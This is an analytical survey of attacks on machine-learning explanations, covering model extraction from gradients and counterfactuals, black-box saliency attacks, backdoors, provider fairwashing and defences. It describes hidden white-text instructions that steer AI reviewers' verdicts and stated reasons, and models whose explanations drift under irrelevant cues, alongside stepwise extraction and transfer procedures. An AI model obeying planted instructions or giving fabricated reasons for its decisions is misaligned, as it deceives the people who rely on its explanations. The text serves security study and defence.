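*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) is the closest test of whether a model's stated reasons can change while its verdict stays the same. Five small language models compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one and explained why. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers then changed something irrelevant, such as a label saying who wrote each summary, and examined the cases where the verdict didn't change.

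The researchers measured how much the explanation changed by converting each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two versions is (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of their lists. It is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. With misleading labels, the distance was between 0.75 and 0.81. Under the stated formula, those distances correspond to cosine similarities of −0.5 or lower, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The researchers may have used a different scale for this test.

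A second set of results is more believable and more relevant to an ordinary writer. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the distance was 0.14 to 0.18 (a cosine similarity of about 0.64 to 0.72), and 30% to 55% of all explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praising it as detail. When they made one summary sound more confident, 48% to 67% of the explanations matched the tone.

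Anyone can pad a text or make it sound confident. But the study selected the cases with unchanged verdicts afterwards and didn't test whether edits could produce a particular false reason. It also has no confidence intervals, and almost any edit would cause some drift. No published study appears to show an ordinary user writing text that makes a model give a chosen false reason while keeping its answer the same. The three manuscripts with detailed outlines suggest that someone could try, perhaps by asking for particular reasons without trying to change the score.

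Changing a model's stated reasons could be worthwhile for an attacker, because people believe well-written reasons. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed more than 200 participants an AI system's answers with different explanations. Participants trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as correct answers with honest ones. The most effective explanations sounded like an expert, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. The attacker in this study controls how the explanation presents the answer but doesn't change the displayed answer. Fan and colleagues assume that the attacker gets this control through malicious prompts, by retraining the model, or by intercepting its text on the way to the reader. Retraining and interception need an insider or an intruder. A malicious prompt might come from an outsider, but the study doesn't test that.

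### Separating documents from instructions

One defence against hidden instructions is to make the model assess a submitted document without following any orders in it. This is difficult because the model receives both its instructions and the document as text. A simpler measure is to give the model only what a person can see, for example by reading the words off an image of the page. This would remove white text but not a visible hint or a confident tone.

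Another option is to keep the document away from whoever makes the final decision. One system in *Beyond Imitation* used a meta-reviewer, a model that combines the individual reviews and never receives the inserted instruction. Its scores changed little by one of the two measures, and the researchers think this design may be part of the reason. The instruction still changed the individual reviews, so the meta-reviewer relied on reasons that had been altered.

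Telling the model to name its sources takes less effort but is unreliable. Gema and colleagues instructed 15 models to attribute every relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. The gap between how open the models' reasoning was about cues from tools and about cues from users narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the reasoning became less open about cues from users.

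Tapwal and colleagues had more success when they made the model work in a fixed order. The model first writes notes on each summary with supporting quotations, then scores the summaries from those notes alone, and then gives a verdict. With padded summaries, the distance between explanations fell to between 0.08 and 0.11. The format may explain part of this drop, since this procedure asks for one sentence of justification and the ordinary one asks for two to four. Asking the model to consider a list of criteria without holding it to fixed notes increased the distance to between 0.22 and 0.28.

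A provider can also use the hint experiment as a check by deleting a suspicious sentence and running the model again. If removing the adviser's opinion changes the bank's recommendation, the opinion influenced it, whether or not the stated reasons mention it. The loan officer must suspect the right sentence and have permission to resubmit the letter, but doesn't need access to the model's weights.

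## Copying a hidden model and borrowing the skill to attack it

An outsider who can't get the gradients of a private model can train a surrogate and use the surrogate's gradients instead. This kind of copying is called model extraction. An attack on explanations would go like this:

1. Send the hidden model many inputs and save its answers, along with any explanations it returns.
2. Train a surrogate to give the same answers and, if possible, the same explanations.
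3. Use the surrogate's weights to build an altered input, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with a public model.
4. Submit the altered input to the hidden model and hope that it has the same effect there.

The last step depends on transferability, which *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines, for attacks on predictions, as the tendency of inputs built to fool one model to fool a different one too. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that inputs built using a simple surrogate, trained with 800 queries, fooled Amazon's commercial classifier 96% of the time and Google's 89% of the time. Those attacks only had to change a label. Whether the same approach works for explanations depends on how closely an outsider can copy the model and whether inputs that produce a false explanation on the copy also produce one on the original.

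### What a single gradient gives away

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* that the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. A gradient explanation from the bank's scoring model would be 10, −15 and 2 for every applicant. The applicant who scored 47 could then work out the starting score. Their three columns contribute 10 × 3 − 15 × 3 + 2 × 6 = −3, so everyone must start with 50 points. With scores alone, they would need four applications to find these four numbers. For a linear model of an image with 150,528 pixel values, an attacker would need 150,529 queries with scores alone, but only one with a gradient explanation.

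SHAP values reveal almost as much about a linear model with independent features. The first applicant, who earns 30,000, gets −10 for income. If a second applicant earns 50,000 and gets +10, the contribution rises by 20 for an extra 20,000 of income, so the weight is 10 per 10,000. The first applicant's −10 then means that the average income in the background data is 40,000. Two explanations reveal every weight and every background average if the applicants differ in every column.

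Milli and colleagues also proved that an attacker can use gradients to copy a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Where the input crosses from one linear piece of the network to the next, one unit switches on or off, and the gradient changes by exactly that unit's weights, up to a sign. The attacker moves along a line through the space of inputs, finds each boundary by repeatedly halving the stretch in which the gradient changes, and subtracts the gradients on either side to get the unit's weights. A few more queries then determine the signs. Copying a network with h hidden units and d inputs takes on the order of h log h gradient queries, compared with at least the order of dh queries for predictions alone. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

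For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained the surrogate to match both the predictions and the gradients. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a surrogate for a small convolutional network classified 95% of digits correctly after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 prediction queries. The 95% measures accuracy on the digits, not agreement with the original network. Each gradient contains at least 784 numbers, one per pixel, so the ten gradient queries returned at least 7,840 numbers. The prediction queries seem to have returned probabilities, although later accounts often describe them as label-only. According to the paper, 784 prediction queries are enough to identify the 784 weights of its simplest network exactly, which would be impossible with bare labels.

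Gradients reduced the number of queries less for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18 on small colour photographs, the reduction was about tenfold and held only up to 75% accuracy. When the attacker guessed the wrong architecture and copied VGG11 with a ResNet-18, gradients helped very little. Copying was harder still when the attacker had no suitable images and used random noise as queries. Ten gradients then gave 84% accuracy on the digits but only 50% on the photographs.

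### Copying from advice to rejected applicants

Few services return raw gradients, but a bank might well give rejected applicants counterfactual explanations, and each one gives someone copying the model two examples instead of one. For example, an applicant who scored 47 might be told that they would have scored 62 with two missed payments instead of three, which shows one case on each side of the 60-point approval threshold.

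In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained surrogates on such pairs and measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the surrogate and the original model gave the same answer. In the table, the attacker has real records from the same source as the training data, and the ranges cover different assumptions about what else the attacker knows.

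| Records | Fidelity, 250 counterfactual queries | Fidelity, predictions only | Queries for predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91.8–92.4% | 81.3% | 8,059 |
| COMPAS | 89.6–91.3% | 71.4% or 85.0% | 1,192 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 97.5–98.0% | 88.5% | 4,948 |

The copies trained on counterfactuals are good, but the prediction-only copies they are compared with are suspiciously bad. On the income data, the prediction-only copy was 76.06% accurate. It would have scored about the same by predicting that everyone earns $50,000 or less, which is true of about 76% of the people in that dataset. On the credit card data, the prediction-only copy was 77.86% accurate, and about 78% of customers don't default. These copies had probably learned to give everyone the same answer. A competent attacker would notice this and fix it by giving the rarer answer more weight in training.

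An attacker who didn't know what real records look like reached 83% to 84% fidelity with 250 made-up income records. The paper presents this as better than ordinary extraction with full knowledge of the data, but it is only two or three points better than a copy that gives everyone the same answer. An attacker who also knew how each column is distributed, which published statistics might reveal, reached 89% to 90%.

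Knowing the architecture hardly mattered. An attacker who didn't know it tried five designs and kept the best, and the resulting copies were about as good as those made with that knowledge. The experiments ran on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, and the code is public. The attacker can prepare all the queries in advance and spread them over several accounts, so 250 of them needn't look unusual. That would still be a lot of loan applications for one person to submit, unless an online form gave instant provisional decisions.

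### Hidden weights and revealing answers

Both studies are old, and newer extraction attacks have improved on them in some ways. A 2026 survey by Oksuz and colleagues reviews 13 extraction studies. Some of the attacks it covers recover decision trees and random forests exactly from counterfactuals, if the service always returns the nearest counterfactual of a particular kind. In another attack, the attacker used LIME and SHAP explanations to choose which features to vary next, and closely copied a simple model of breast cancer data with 100 queries. The same approach failed on images because the importance of single pixels gave the attacker too little information.

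The survey separates knowledge of a model from what its interface discloses, because gradients from a service with secret weights can have "near-white-box learning value". Pachl and colleagues treat access to the parameters as something a person either has or lacks, but an outsider may be able to build a usable substitute for the model from the provider's explanations.

Some forms of explanation help an attacker copy a model more than others. An attack called MEGEX, which uses no real images, copied a photograph classifier to 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries, compared with 20 million using predictions alone. At one query per second, that is 29 days instead of 231. Smoothed versions of the gradient worked well on simpler images but less well on photographs. An ordinary saliency map, which omits the signs of the gradient values, contains much less information than the raw gradient.

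Oksuz and colleagues also warn that many studies improve the attack and add explanations at the same time, so the explanations get credit for both changes. In one of the cleaner comparisons, adding explanations raised the copy's accuracy by one to two percentage points on two simple image collections and by seven to nine on two harder ones. Those gains are useful to an attacker but much more modest than a hundredfold saving.

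Withholding explanations doesn't fully solve the provider's problem, because attackers who generated their own kept part of the advantage.

### Same decisions, different explanations

Extraction studies mostly measure whether a copy gives the right answers. An attacker targeting explanations also needs the copy to have the right gradients, and a copy can agree with the original on every real case but have completely different gradients.

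For example, the bank's form records time in the job in both years and months. The scoring models with and without the extra term give every real applicant the same score but have very different slopes, so a surrogate trained on those scores could match either one. The surrogate would have 100% fidelity, but an attack built from its gradients might still be useless.

Training on explanations as well as answers would tell these two versions apart. But the attacks on saliency maps also use how the gradient changes from one image to the next, and a copy that matches the original's gradients at a few hundred points may not match how they change between those points. Oksuz and colleagues note that only a few studies compare the copy's explanations with the original's, and their survey leaves out attacks that only manipulate an explanation.

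### Whether the attack carries over

The most encouraging results for an attacker come from Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*. They wanted to change the label of a photograph while keeping its heatmap normal. Instead of copying the hidden model, they started from a different public one:

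1. Use the public model's gradients to make several altered versions of the photograph, each with a new label and nearly the original heatmap.
2. Submit two of them to the hidden model and see which comes closer to changing its label.
3. Mix the two, add a few random changes, and replace the worse one with the result.
4. Repeat until the hidden model changes its label.

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with no pixel value changed by more than 8, the attack succeeded 99% of the time from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-169, using about 210 queries on average, and 100% of the time in the other direction, using about 189. The search used only the hidden model's predictions. Its heatmaps still resembled the originals, even though the attacker never saw them.

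The result is less general than it looks, because the starting images were built to preserve heatmaps from CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and the test used CAM as well. The paper nonetheless describes the attack as needing no knowledge of the explanation method. It also doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary attack on the label, which would show how much the heatmaps would have moved anyway. Two good classifiers will both tend to highlight the dog in a photograph of a dog, so a normal heatmap on one model may often be normal on the other.

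A longer paper from the same team, *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), covers four networks and two explanation methods. The attack used about 150 queries on average. The paper also tested the finished images on other models. The images changed the label 69% of the time, and their heatmaps overlapped with the originals by 90%.

Attacks that spoil an explanation but keep the label transfer less well. Ivankay and colleagues swapped words in texts to fool one model and explanation method, then tried the altered texts on others. With about a tenth of the words changed, the best of these transfers lowered the correlation between old and new explanations by roughly 0.4 more than random synonyms did. All of them were much less effective than attacking the model directly. The X-Shift images similarly lost strength when Babadi and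 Karimipour moved them between CLIP models of different sizes.

Attacks appear to transfer worst when the attacker wants to produce a particular false explanation. When Noppel and Wressnegger tried their composite attack on separately trained models, the heatmap ended up almost as far from its target as if they had never searched for the right pixels.

None of these tests used a surrogate made by querying the hidden model. A surrogate trained to match the model's explanations might work better than an unrelated public model, or it might work worse, because a copy made from a few hundred queries is cruder than a network trained on a million photographs. No one seems to have tested the full attack, in which the attacker queries the hidden model, trains a copy, and uses the copy to make the original produce a chosen false explanation.

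An attacker doesn't need reliable transfer if the service shows its explanations, because they can check each attempt. If one altered image in ten works and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The attacker could also start from an image altered using the copy and improve it with queries, as Abdukhamidov and colleagues did. That might reduce AttaXAI's search for a chosen map to far fewer than 50,000 queries, but nobody has shown that it does.

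### Code, libraries and coding agents

A copy of the model gives an outsider access but not the skill to attack it. Software can supply much of that skill, since several of the attacks have public code and libraries such as Captum compute the explanations. Without such code, even Mia and Pritom mostly failed to rebuild an attack.

Ready-made tools are more developed for attacks on predictions than for attacks on explanations. The documentation of Dreadnode, a company that makes security-testing tools for AI, lists routines that fool a classifier using only its labels, and others that change the label of a text with as few edits as possible. None of these routines attack explanations. Adapting one would mean replacing its goal of changing the label with a measure of how far the explanation is from the attacker's target. This is a small change to a program that already works with scores, but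 a routine that receives only labels would have nothing to measure.

AI coding agents can make such changes. They can also install old software, find out why a script fails, and run an experiment repeatedly with different settings. These tasks are most of the work of getting a downloaded attack to run. Agents can't supply the weights of a private model, an account with unlimited queries, or control over the image that reaches a hospital's system. They therefore help most where access is already easy, as with public models and services that return detailed explanations.

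No one knows how far this gets a beginner. In the attack studies discussed so far, researchers ran the attacks themselves, and none of the studies measured what novices could do with the released code, with or without a coding agent. A useful experiment would give people with no machine-learning background the same model, query limit and target explanation, let half of them use a coding agent, and count how many in each group succeed. Pachl and colleagues' statement that end users might exploit available tools is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it yet.

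### What real attackers do

Even people with the skill to use gradients may not bother. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers of real machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model.

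They also studied a working detector of phishing websites. In July 2022 it classified some 9,000 pages with low confidence. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the researchers examined a few of the others and found decades-old tricks. This sample would miss a successful gradient attack, because the detector would classify the page as harmless with high confidence. An incident database also misses attacks that nobody notices. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", which is more cautious than their paper's title.

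Their more direct evidence comes from a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the human work an attack takes. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

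More recent papers repeat the point without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could use random trial and error instead of gradients, as AttaXAI does.

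All of this concerns attacks on predictions, but the pattern probably holds for attacks on explanations. Researchers needed no surrogate model to hide instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts with white text, and a company needs none to rerun LIME until it gets a convenient explanation.

Apruzzese and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that attackers choose the easiest method that works. They collected their evidence before coding agents were in wide use. If an agent can set up a gradient attack in an afternoon, that attack may become the easiest option for some targets, and the finding would no longer hold for them. But attackers who target explanations could still choose methods that require no technical work.

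## What each attack requires, and who could carry it out

Attackers looking for the easiest method will start from the access they already have. The table compares the attacks by the knowledge and access they require. "Least privileged attacker" means the person with the least access who could plausibly succeed, assuming the service shows the information the attacker needs to see.

| Attack | Must know | Changes | Queries to the live system | Skill | Least privileged attacker | Who is deceived |
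|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient edit | Parameters and architecture; for a chosen map, also the explanation method | One image | None | Running research code | Outsider if the weights are public, otherwise someone with a copy | Reader of that explanation |
| AttaXAI | Nothing about the model | One image | Up to 50,000, all returning scores and a map | Running research code | Customer with a programming interface | Reader of that explanation |
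| *eXIAA* | Nothing about the model | One image | About 500, one returning an explanation | Short script | User who sees scores and an explanation | Reader, but the false map is left to chance |
| Random noise | Nothing | One image | None | Photo editor | Any end user | Reader, but the false map is left to chance |
| Synonym swaps | Nothing about the model | One text | Roughly 120 for a short news item | Running research code | User who sees scores and word-level explanations | Reader, but the false scores are left to chance |
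| Cue or hidden instruction | Nothing | One document | None | Word processor | Anyone who submits a document | Loan officer or editor |
| Copying the model, then a gradient edit | Nothing at first | One input | Hundreds to millions | Machine-learning engineer | Outsider with query access, though the full attack is untested | Reader of that explanation |
| Detector for LIME or SHAP queries | Which of the two the auditor uses | Software in front of the model | None | Training a standard classifier | Engineer who controls that software | Auditor |
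| False surrogate, or rerunning LIME | Nothing about the model's internals | The explanation | In-house only | Low to moderate | Employee who chooses explanations | Customer |
| Retraining or planting a backdoor | Parameters, architecture and explanation method | The model | None | Machine-learning engineer | Developer, contractor or publisher of a model | Anyone who relies on the model's explanations |
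| Using a planted backdoor | The trigger | One input | None | None | End user who learns the trigger | Security analyst |
| Biased background sample | That the auditor uses SHAP, and the likely tests | Records used for comparison | In-house only | Data analyst | Person who supplies the records | Auditor |
| X-hacking | Nothing about a deployed model | Which model gets reported | None | Data analyst | Analyst who chooses the model | Readers of the analysis |

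Attackers need a model's parameters to steer a saliency map efficiently or to retrain the model. In the other cases, they make up for not having the parameters by sending many queries, controlling what the recipient sees, or accepting a result they can't choose.

The attacks that take the least skill are available to people with the least access and people with the most. An end user can add noise to an image with a photo editor, and an employee can rerun LIME with a mouse click. The attackers who need mathematics are mostly people with intermediate access, who want a particular false explanation but don't control the system that produces it.

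Mia and Pritom similarly compared six attacks on tables of security data. They marked two as open to "anyone" and rated both hard. One was Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack, which mostly failed when they rebuilt it. The other, a genetic algorithm that alters data to change SHAP values, also had little effect. The feature rankings before and after the attack had a correlation of at least 0.92.

They assigned the other four attacks to an "auditor", an odd label because the auditor is usually the person being deceived. All four require control over the model or its data, and all four made a sensitive feature look less important in at least some tests. The one they rated easy wraps the model in code that swaps the scores of neighbouring cases. In one test, this moved the sensitive feature from second place to last in SHAP's ranking, but two more aggressive versions of the attack left its importance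 visible. Six attacks are a small sample, but in these tests control over the system mattered more than technical difficulty.

### What two surveys can and can't count

Baniecki and Biecek list 25 works and mark each as specific to neural networks or applicable to any model. Two of them use explanations to find out whether someone's record was in the training data, which isn't an attack on the explanation. Of the remaining 23, 14 are specific to neural networks and nine work on any model. Sorting them by what the attacker changes as well gives a better idea of who could use them:

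| What the attacker changes | Neural networks only | Any model |
|---|---|---|
| The input to be explained | 6 | 3 |
| Other data | 1 | 3 |
| The model | 4 | 2 |
| The model and data | 3 | 0 |
| The explanation | 0 | 1 |

Only nine of the 23 attacks change just the input. The other 14, including six of the nine attacks that work on any model, need some control over the model, its data or the explanation. For example, Slack and colleagues' detector works with any model, but a customer can't install it.

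An attack specific to neural networks doesn't necessarily need the weights, either. Baniecki and Biecek classify Kuppa and Le-Khac's attack as specific to neural networks, but Pachl and colleagues cite it as an example of attacks that need no knowledge of the target model. If none of the nine attacks that work on any model needs the weights, at most 13 of the 23 attacks (57%) do.

Noppel and Wressnegger sort 31 attacks by what the attacker changes. Sixteen change only the input, six only the model, five both, and four the whole system. The ability to submit a picture isn't enough to carry out all 16 input-only attacks. AttaXAI works without the model's weights, but an attacker needs all of them to carry out Ghorbani and colleagues' attack.

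In 21 of the 31 entries, the researchers attacked only explanation methods that use the model's parameters. People who study such methods normally have the gradients already and will naturally use them in an attack, whether or not a real attacker could. This may partly explain why the researchers assume full access to the model.

The number of papers on an attack doesn't measure how many people carry it out. Researchers publish new methods, so an old trick like rerunning LIME appears once or not at all, however many companies use it, while minor variations on gradient attacks can fill many rows. Both surveys also predate most research on language models' stated reasons, which an end user can attack with the least access.

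### Who gains from a false explanation

Most end users have no reason to attack an explanation. Someone who has been refused a loan wants the loan, and a different reason for the refusal won't help. If nobody else reads the explanation, changing it deceives nobody. Attacking the decision makes more sense for them, and Pachl and colleagues consider it more feasible to use explanations to change a prediction than to attack the explanations.

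An end user therefore needs someone else who reads the explanation and can act on it. Suppose a detector flags a program as malware, and a security analyst checks the reasons before blocking it. Mia and Pritom point out that a manipulated explanation could persuade the analyst that the program is harmless. The malware's author may not need any particular false explanation, because a meaningless one can make a correct alarm look like a mistake. The same could happen when a moderator reviews a post that a filter has flagged. Making an explanation meaningless is also the kind of attack an end user can most easily manage.

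A patient has a less obvious reason to mislead their own doctor. Someone else might profit from the wrong treatment, but would need a way to alter the scan.

What an attack requires also depends on the reader's expertise. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* argues that almost any false explanation can work on a reader with no expertise, while an expert will accept only an ambiguous one, such as a heatmap that highlights a second object in the picture. Attacking the explanation is pointless where decisions come too fast for anyone to review them, as in a self-driving car. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study by Schneider and colleagues in which manipulated explanations deceived many of the 140 online workers who judged whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

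An end user could also use a misleading explanation to convince someone outside the bank. An applicant rejected by a bank might alter the application so that the explanation makes the refusal appear to be based on religion, then show the explanation to a journalist. The bank could check the claim by rerunning the explanation on the original application, so the attack would work best against a bank that couldn't or wouldn't do this.

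A provider has a motive to manipulate explanations when someone might challenge its decisions. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a loan refusal. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most useful explanation. When a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation against it, so the bank benefits from one that leaves nothing to contest. A false explanation could damage the applicant's trust, but that matters less to the bank in a single transaction than in a long relationship.

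An audit strengthens this motive. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) identifies regulation and public image as a company's two incentives to care about its effect on society, and notes that the company only has to appear fair to satisfy both. An employee whose product can't launch until it passes an audit has a personal reason to cheat, even if the company would disapprove.

Providers also have many explanations to choose from. Using a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German Credit data. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations of the same prediction for the two models. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites a finding that fairwashing can't be completely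 ruled out.

Some providers may not need to manipulate the explanation. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how a company can choose the test sample to get a good fairness score.

### A claimant with a photograph

Suppose an insurer's model sorts photographs of damaged cars into collision, hail and wear, and a claims handler sees the label with a heatmap. A claimant submits a photograph of an old dent, and the model correctly answers "wear". The claimant wants the heatmap to highlight the pavement, so that the handler decides the model is confused and overrules it. To try this with *eXIAA*, the claimant would need:

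- permission to upload a file, instead of taking the picture inside the insurer's app
- an edit that survives any resizing and compression
- the model's scores for the photograph, to find the runner-up class
- a pool of pictures from that class, with the model's scores for them
- an explanation of the best of those pictures
- a way to check that the label hasn't changed
- a handler who reads heatmaps and has the authority to overrule the model

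The claimant may be able to upload a file, and pictures of damaged cars are easy to find. But an insurer has little reason to show claimants its scores or heatmaps, and dozens of test claims would attract attention. Even with everything on the list, the claimant couldn't choose where the heatmap moved. Adding random noise is more realistic, but the handler might ask for a clearer photograph.

A repair garage that files hundreds of claims a year would be better placed, because it sees which claims the insurer pays and can learn from them. If the insurer rents its model from a company that sells accounts to anyone, the garage could also buy an account and practise on the model. It wouldn't need a job at the insurer or the model's weights, but sending a photograph of a different car would still be easier.

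### Real cases of false reasons

The closest known case of a provider inventing reasons involves bank staff and is not known to have involved an explanation method. In 2023 the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, ordered Citi to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against credit card applicants it believed were Armenian American. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) dates the violations from at least 2015 through 2021. Financial Planning's *Citi will pay $26M to settle CFPB claims of bias* reports that employees gave extra scrutiny to surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan", and that Citi settled without admitting wrongdoing.

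US law requires lenders to tell applicants why they refused them credit. According to *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on Press Call*, Citi refused people who could meet all its criteria, then invented reasons that made the refusals look like the applicants' fault. Supervisors told employees not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines.

If the CFPB's account is right, Citi gave applicants false reasons for refusing them, as the bouncer does in Le Merrer and Trédan's example. Inventing the reasons took no technical skill, and an applicant with a single refusal letter could hardly have detected the lie. A bank that uses a model to make decisions would have the same motive and could use software to produce the false reasons.

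The best real examples of attacks on AI-written explanations are the manuscripts with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, especially the three whose instructions specified reasons as well as a verdict. The altered CT scan and the disguised fraud that Pachl and colleagues describe are hypothetical.

Incident reports are a poor guide to how often companies rerun LIME until they get an explanation they like, because the companies might keep no record of the earlier attempts.

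### Restricting what people can see and do

Providers can withhold some of what outsiders need for an attack. Pachl and colleagues recommend disclosing only as much as the purpose requires, limiting detailed explanations to authorised people, and signing explanations digitally. A signature lets readers detect whether an intruder changed an explanation after the provider issued it, but it doesn't prevent the provider from signing a false explanation.

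| Restriction | Whom it hinders | Whom it doesn't stop | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding class scores | Outsiders who use *eXIAA* or copy the model | Users who add noise or write cues, anyone with a public copy, the provider | The loan applicant who scored 47 can't see how far they were from 60 |
| Coarser explanations | Outsiders who use AttaXAI or copy the model from gradients | The same people | A radiologist may lose useful detail |
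| Query limits | Outsiders who use AttaXAI | Anyone who needs few queries or none | Customers and auditors can't test the model properly |
| Auditor computes the explanations | Providers that explain a surrogate or rerun LIME | Providers that detect the auditor's queries or retrain the model, users who alter inputs | The provider must give access to the model and perhaps to personal data |

A limit of 100 queries a day makes AttaXAI impractical, but the 500 queries in *eXIAA* would take five days, or less if the attacker used several accounts.

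Oksuz and colleagues review mixed results from tests of such defences against copying and privacy attacks. In one test, slightly altering explanations before release changed the copied model's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Another defence, MemGuard, distorts a model's scores so that attackers can't tell whose records were in the training data. Attackers who also received explanations still reached an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hiding or distorting one output may achieve little if another reveals the same information.

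Clipping, masking and adding noise to explanations worked better, cutting this kind of leak by 46.5% to 95% while reducing usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. These tests didn't measure whether an attacker could still falsify an explanation. Adding noise is an awkward defence against someone who only wants to spoil an explanation, because the noise itself makes the explanation somewhat less accurate.

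Restrictions that hinder outsiders can also protect a dishonest provider. A limit of ten queries a day would stretch AttaXAI's full search to almost 14 years, but it would also slow down a customer trying to prove discrimination by comparing pairs of applications, as Le Merrer and Trédan suggest. Based on their German Credit figures, that customer would need between three weeks and eleven months. Hiding scores and explanations makes customers even more dependent on the provider's word.

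Separate rules for users and auditors would avoid much of this conflict. User accounts could have tight limits, while auditors could send many more queries and choose the background data. Auditors' queries would still have to look like ordinary ones.

Bordt and colleagues doubt that an auditor with this much access needs explanations, and argue that it is usually better to test the decisions directly. In the bank example, the auditor could compare pairs of applications that differ only in sex. Comparing the refusal rates of similarly qualified men and women might also reveal bias through a feature that stands in for sex. Where society is unwilling to give the provider any discretion, Bordt and colleagues would forbid black-box models and favour ones that people can read directly. The bank's simple scoring model would qualify. If the bank published its weights and proved that it used them,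 applicants could check their own scores, but competitors could copy the model.
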